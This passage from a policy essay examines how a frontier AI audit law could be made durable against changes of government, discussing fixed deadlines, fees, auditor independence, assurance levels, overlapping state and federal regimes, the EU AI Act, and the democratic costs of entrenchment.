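A more basic problem is that the statistical studies count closures and miss agencies that stay open but become ineffectual. Carpenter and Lewis considered this and set it aside, partly because they thought budget cuts left few agencies ineffectual, and partly because such cuts often come before a formal termination. Their method would count the consumer finance bureau as a survivor, along with Chile's price office in its idle years in the 1930s.

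The Food Standards Agency, which inspects food safety in Britain, shows how the figures can leave out a smaller change. According to Greasley and Hanretty, press reports after the 2010 election suggested that the new coalition might abolish it. The agency survived, but lost responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what the seller claimed. Horse meat later turned up in ready meals labelled as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

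## How a frontier AI audit law could be built to last

A frontier AI audit law could stay in force while the checking behind it shrank, as checking did at Britain's Food Standards Agency. Developers might keep hiring an auditor and publishing a report every year long after a new government had stopped supervising the auditors or let audit standards fall behind the technology.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the main federal proposal, think AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Earlier cases give this view modest support. Both parties voted to create the accounting oversight board in 2002, yet the House voted to end it in 2025. The law authorizing Medicare's drug negotiations passed without a Republican vote, and the negotiations continued under a Republican president.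 A law's durability also depends much on mundane details, especially what happens when the officials in charge choose not to act.

### When officials do nothing

A statute protects an audit duty better than an executive order, which the next president can revoke alone. But a statute keeps audits going only if its duties apply even when an official is unwilling to act.

The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill of November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful new model before releasing it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This clause is a fair protection against officials who delay reviews, but it would also let a hostile administration end the reviews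 by assigning nobody to them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds a similar clause in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

If the law instead requires developers to hire an auditor by a fixed date, whatever the government does, an official cannot stop the audit by doing nothing. Illinois takes this approach, and so does the FRONTIER Act for its yearly compliance audit. But the Act would also require the largest developers to use an independent verification organisation (IVO), and that requirement would apply only after an Under Secretary of Commerce had licensed one. Congress could require these developers to choose an organisation that meets criteria in the statute if the Under Secretary has licensed none after, say, eighteen months. Some of those organisations might do poor work, but the largest developers would at least be assessed.

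Rules on appointing and dismissing the supervisor protect less than they once did, because the president can now probably remove almost anyone who runs a federal regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the accounting oversight board, and suggest that several governments could appoint and remove its members. That would make it hard for any one government to capture. But it is doubtful that American courts would let such a body punish auditors if the president had no control over it. A more modest rule would let officials stay until their successors arrive, which Mexico's transparency institute did not allow, but it would not prevent dismissals.

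Illinois will charge developers for the cost of administering its act, which is safer than relying on a yearly vote. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have given the government's AI testing office $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times the office's present budget, but a later Congress could have cancelled it. Fees are vulnerable too if an official has to request them. The consumer finance bureau's own director declined to request its money. A statute could set the fee by formula and make it due on a fixed date, so that nobody has to ask for it.

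### Four levels of assurance

A law that requires only "an audit" can be met with a very shallow one. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and therefore how far anyone can rely on the conclusion. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
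| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests and answers for several versions, including the model's written reasoning, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals; samples of training and test logs; all safeguards removable | Safety documents, records of decisions, incidents and computing use, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
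| 3: high | Several years | Full access to every model, its training data and detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus tamper-evident records and checks on the computing hardware | As level 3, plus short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

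The developer in the earlier example promised to hold back any model that scored above 60 on a test for biological weapons. At level 1, an auditor could run a similar test, but she would largely have to trust the company about everything else. At level 2, she would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model she examined is the one customers use. She could still miss a second, more dangerous model that the company had never mentioned. At level 3, records of computing use would reveal most large training runs the company had hidden. Level 4 is for a developer that may be actively cheating, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

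They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately. Levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027, but only with heavy, early investment.

A statute could protect the depth of audits by listing the access an auditor must have at each level. If a later regulator issued a rule allowing less access, an auditor or a state could challenge it in court and ask a judge to compare it with the list.

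### A fixed duty and changing tests

The tests themselves are harder to write into law. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find that audits of how the company makes decisions stay valid longest, while audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, as users discover new ways around its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit could reach a model after its developer had released three newer ones.

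The usual approach is to put the audit requirement in the statute and let an agency or standards body revise the tests. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wants lawmakers to decide first what an audit would measure. He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, as Keith reports.

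An agency that can revise audit standards can also weaken them. Khan warns that a body which updates its own standards stays open to influence from the most technically capable party that appears before it, which in this field is usually a developer. American administrative law helps a little, because an agency must normally publish a proposed change to a binding rule, invite comments and give its reasons. A statute could also keep each standard in force until another replaces it, so that if the agency did nothing, auditors would have outdated tests rather than none.

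The threshold for coverage can also become outdated. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both count the computing operations used in training, but Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it works. A dangerous model might therefore fall below the threshold, and the federal bill would not let the Under Secretary lower it.

### Public inspectors and private auditors

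*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine settings, including civil aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where accidents could do great harm, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. The paper recommends that public inspectors take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could examine the model's outward behaviour and the company's governance and security. The comparison describes what governments do but does not measure which arrangements work best.

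Public inspectors have practical advantages over private auditors for AI. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Khan adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from scratch. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. A president can also order public inspectors to stop work, as happened to the consumer finance bureau's examiners, but cannot give that order to a private auditor whom the law requires a developer to hire.

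A law that relies on private auditors needs enough of them. English councils learned that a government cannot make firms bid for audit work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. A small public team could conduct audits when no private auditor was available, and would also give the supervisor some staff with auditing experience.

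### Defenders and captives

Private auditors would have a reason to defend the law, since it would provide their income, but they might be a weak lobby. If the law covered ten developers and each paid $1 million a year for a level 2 audit, the market would be worth $10 million a year, enough to employ perhaps a few dozen specialists. Large accounting firms would bring more influence if they saw frontier audits as a way to win work checking AI systems for banks and hospitals.

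Auditors who defend the law may still do poor audits. A lenient auditor earns the same fee as a strict one and may keep the client longer, and both lose the work if the legislature repeals the audit requirement. The profession could therefore defend the law while deferring to the developers it audits, which would leave the law in force with little real inspection.

Stein and colleagues expect auditors to be lenient if the audited company decides whether to hire them again, and to compete on quality if a public body does. A 2013 study they cite, by Esther Duflo and others, tested another arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a common pool, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions. Measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier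 than judging a frontier model, but auditors have the same incentive to be lenient when the company they audit decides whether to rehire them.

Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. That limit would be hard to meet with so few AI developers, since an auditor with five equal clients gets 20 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator might pay instead of the developer, but they think there is too little evidence to choose among these. At level 3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

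Each way of paying auditors gives someone leverage over them. When developers pay them directly, a hostile government cannot cut off the money, but the auditors depend on the companies they examine. A common fund ends that dependence, but a government could freeze the fund. As a compromise, developers could keep paying directly while an independent body assigned the auditors by rota, so that a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring her again.

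### Audits before the next inauguration

An inspection law is especially vulnerable before it has produced anything, as Colorado's AI Act and Medicare's payment board both were. The Illinois audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, so some reports should be public before the next US president takes office on January 20, 2029. The first federal IVO reports might come later than that, even if the FRONTIER Act became law as early as June 2027. The Under Secretary could finish the licensing rules on time that December and issue the first licence six months later, but the largest developers might still have until June 2029 to hire an IVO.

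Starting too early is also risky. If the law demands more audits than competent people can carry out, weak auditors will do the rest, and a scandal in the first year could discredit the whole scheme. Level 1 audits are already possible, so a law could require them within months and level 2 audits a year or two later.

Early reports protect the law only if people outside the government can read them. The White House could stop the AI testing office from publishing because the office worked for the president. Stopping a developer or an auditor that is required by statute to publish would be much harder.

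Redaction is the main loophole. Khan says that OpenAI's framework allows redactions on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything, such as security and trade secrets, and that its yearly audit would not check what a company had removed. A law could require the auditor to confirm that the public summary is fair, and could name an arbitrator for disputes. Developers do have secrets to protect, and one critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* fears that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" would put those secrets at risk. Having auditors read the most sensitive documents only on the company's premises, as Illinois allows, would reduce the risk of leaks.

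### Enforcers outside Washington

If a president stopped enforcing the FRONTIER Act, a few determined state attorneys general could keep suing developers under it, unless Congress repealed it. They would also need evidence, but the audit reports they received would be redacted, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation. Letting whistleblowers report to the states would be most useful when federal officials had lost interest in enforcing the act.

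Private contracts could carry similar terms. A hospital might buy a model only if an auditor had examined it at level 2, and an insurer might charge more without such an audit. A new president cannot revoke those contracts, and the buyers would have reason to complain if the audits stopped. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits for the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. A later government could drop that policy without a vote, but states and foreign governments could keep requiring audits for their own purchases.

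But contracts cannot cover every risk. Some developers sell little to businesses or do not sell at all, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary failures of AI products, because the dangers of developing frontier models are too uncertain to price. A customer such as a hospital also has little reason to ask how well a laboratory guards its unreleased models.

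### Three regimes instead of one

Several audit regimes should be harder to disable than one. Suppose opponents have a 6 per cent chance each year of disabling a regime, either by repealing it or by making it ineffective. This figure is invented, but it lies between the yearly closure rates found for American and British agencies. The regime would then have a 94 per cent chance of lasting one year and about a 61 per cent chance (0.94^8) of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms.

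Suppose three such regimes, one federal and two in different states, cover the same developers, and each has a 0.39 chance of failing within eight years, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.39³, or about 0.06, so the chance that at least one lasts is about 0.94.

A federal ceiling would undo this gain by barring the two state audits, leaving only the federal regime, with its 0.61 chance of lasting. With no federal law at all, the chance that at least one of the two state regimes lasted would be 0.85. The outcome is worse if a later government makes the federal audits ineffective without repealing the law, because the bar on state audits then stays in force.

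Shared political swings can have a similar effect. Suppose that each year there is a 4 per cent risk of an event that disables all three regimes together, such as a national backlash against AI rules. Each regime also faces a separate yearly risk of just over 2 per cent, so any single one still has a 0.61 chance of lasting eight years. The chance of avoiding a shared event for eight years is only 0.72, and adding more regimes cannot raise the chance that at least one survives above that. With three regimes, that chance is about 0.72, compared with 0.94 if they failed independently.

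American elections often swing toward the same party in Washington and several states at once, as they did in November 2026. The Democratic swing that month probably helped supporters of AI rules, but the next swing could hurt them at both levels.

Several offices inside the federal government would be even less independent of one another, because the same president directs the main agency in each of three AI bills. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department, and the American AI Security Act relies mainly on the National Security Agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

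### The European Union's AI Act

A foreign regime is less exposed to American elections. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to general-purpose models on the market in any of the 27 member states, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

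The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these enforcement powers to take effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

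The Act does not require a yearly outside audit. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code calls for independent external evaluation. But Brundage and colleagues note that the evaluation requirement applies only as far as the developer can find qualified assessors. Gomez and colleagues add that the code's commitment on assurance requires reports to the company's board and puts no direct duty on an outside auditor.

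Repealing the Act would take a proposal from the Commission, the agreement of the European Parliament and the support of most member governments, which face elections at different times. This strongly protects the Act against a political swing in any one country. However, the Commission has powers to evaluate models but no duty to use them, so it could make this part of the Act ineffective by not using them.

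Postponement is also much easier than repeal. The Digital Omnibus amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, were due to apply. They moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The delay did not cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but supporters of an audit duty that has not yet started should expect similar attempts to postpone it.

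### Illinois and the two FRONTIER versions

The Illinois law is well protected against official inaction because its audit duty has a fixed date and needs no licence or appropriation. It does less to ensure that audits are good, since developers choose and pay their auditors and no public body checks the work. Auditors may see the documents they reasonably need, much as at level 2, but the law does not require them to test a model. Enforcement also depends on one official, the state attorney general.

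The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a better test, because an IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time, which resembles level 3. But the developer would still choose its own IVO, which falls short of level 3's rules on independence. The scheme would also depend heavily on one Under Secretary.

The bill's greatest weakness is its preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill preempted fewer state laws but still barred the state audits that would serve as a backup. Delaying preemption until after the first federal audit reports would at least avoid a period with neither state nor federal audits, which Khan also worries about with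 OpenAI's framework.

The November revision, which sets only a floor, would restore some of the benefit of separate regimes, even if Illinois accepted federal audits in place of its own. The Illinois duty would apply again if Congress later repealed the federal law, but Illinois would first have to withdraw its recognition of the federal audits if officials let them become a formality. Changing the ceiling to a floor does not supply the missing deadline for a first IVO licence. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, also opposes a ceiling and is drafting his own bill on AI testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast.

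### Whether the law should be hard to repeal

These protections weaken democratic control over the law. People who elect a party that promised to end AI audits are entitled to see it end them. If the law survives because its founders spread enforcement among several governments, secured its funding in advance and created an industry to defend it, an earlier majority is governing a later one. The founders may also be wrong. Khan points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers that most worry supporters of audits. Rules written in 2027 could make companies spend years checking the wrong things.

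Bad rules may be especially hard to remove once people profit from them. Auditors would want to keep their fees, and large developers might come to like a requirement that costs smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit takes 2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 million and 0.02 per cent from one that earns $5 billion. Khan compares audits and government tests to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. Representative Sam Liccardo of California, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), says that large developers and safety advocates both already support third-party auditing. He sees this as a reason to move quickly, but a critic could see it as incumbents agreeing to a rule that protects them.

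Chile is also a warning, because Allende took over factories using powers that earlier presidents had left in law. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, with safeguards that include a hearing and court review, but a later president might still try to use that power against a company he disliked.

Defenders of a durable law can reply that repeal differs from neglect. Fixed dates, automatic fees and enforcement by the states stop officials from ending the audits while the law remains in force, which is usually harder for voters to notice than repeal. A majority can still repeal the law in a recorded vote. This is a good defense of those features, but it does not justify the Senate's 60-vote rule, which can preserve a law after most voters have turned against it, or deliberately creating an industry that will lobby for the law whether or not it works.

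Audits also bind a later government less than most regulation does, because they produce information. A new majority can read the same reports and decide the risk is worth taking. This defence applies better to the Illinois audit than to the IVO assessments, which would judge what level of risk is acceptable.

Auditing too little can also be harder to correct than auditing too much. If audits stop for two years while developers train far more capable models, a later government can restart the audits, but it cannot recover a model that thieves copied in the meantime. A useless audit mostly wastes money and time, though delaying a useful product can also cause deaths. The argument depends on audits catching serious dangers, and frontier audits have too short a record to show how often they do.

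A sunset clause deals most directly with the fear of locking in bad rules, because it makes the legislature review the law. Its weakness, as the wartime price office showed, is that opponents need only wait or demand concessions as the deadline approaches. The June draft reduced this problem by making the audit duties and the freeze on state laws expire together after three years, so developers who wanted to keep the freeze would also have needed Congress to act. They could still have demanded weaker audits in exchange, and after delays in licensing IVOs, Congress might have had only a few reports to judge by. Utah's Doug Fiefia objected to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is also a reason to review audit rules often.

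A scheduled review without automatic expiry would keep much of the benefit of a sunset clause. The law could require an independent evaluation in its fifth year and then a vote in each chamber on whether to keep, amend or repeal it. Congress could avoid the vote by changing its own procedure, as the House did with the rules protecting Medicare's payment board, but the audits would still continue. The power to suspend a model is more open to abuse, so it should lapse unless Congress votes to keep it.
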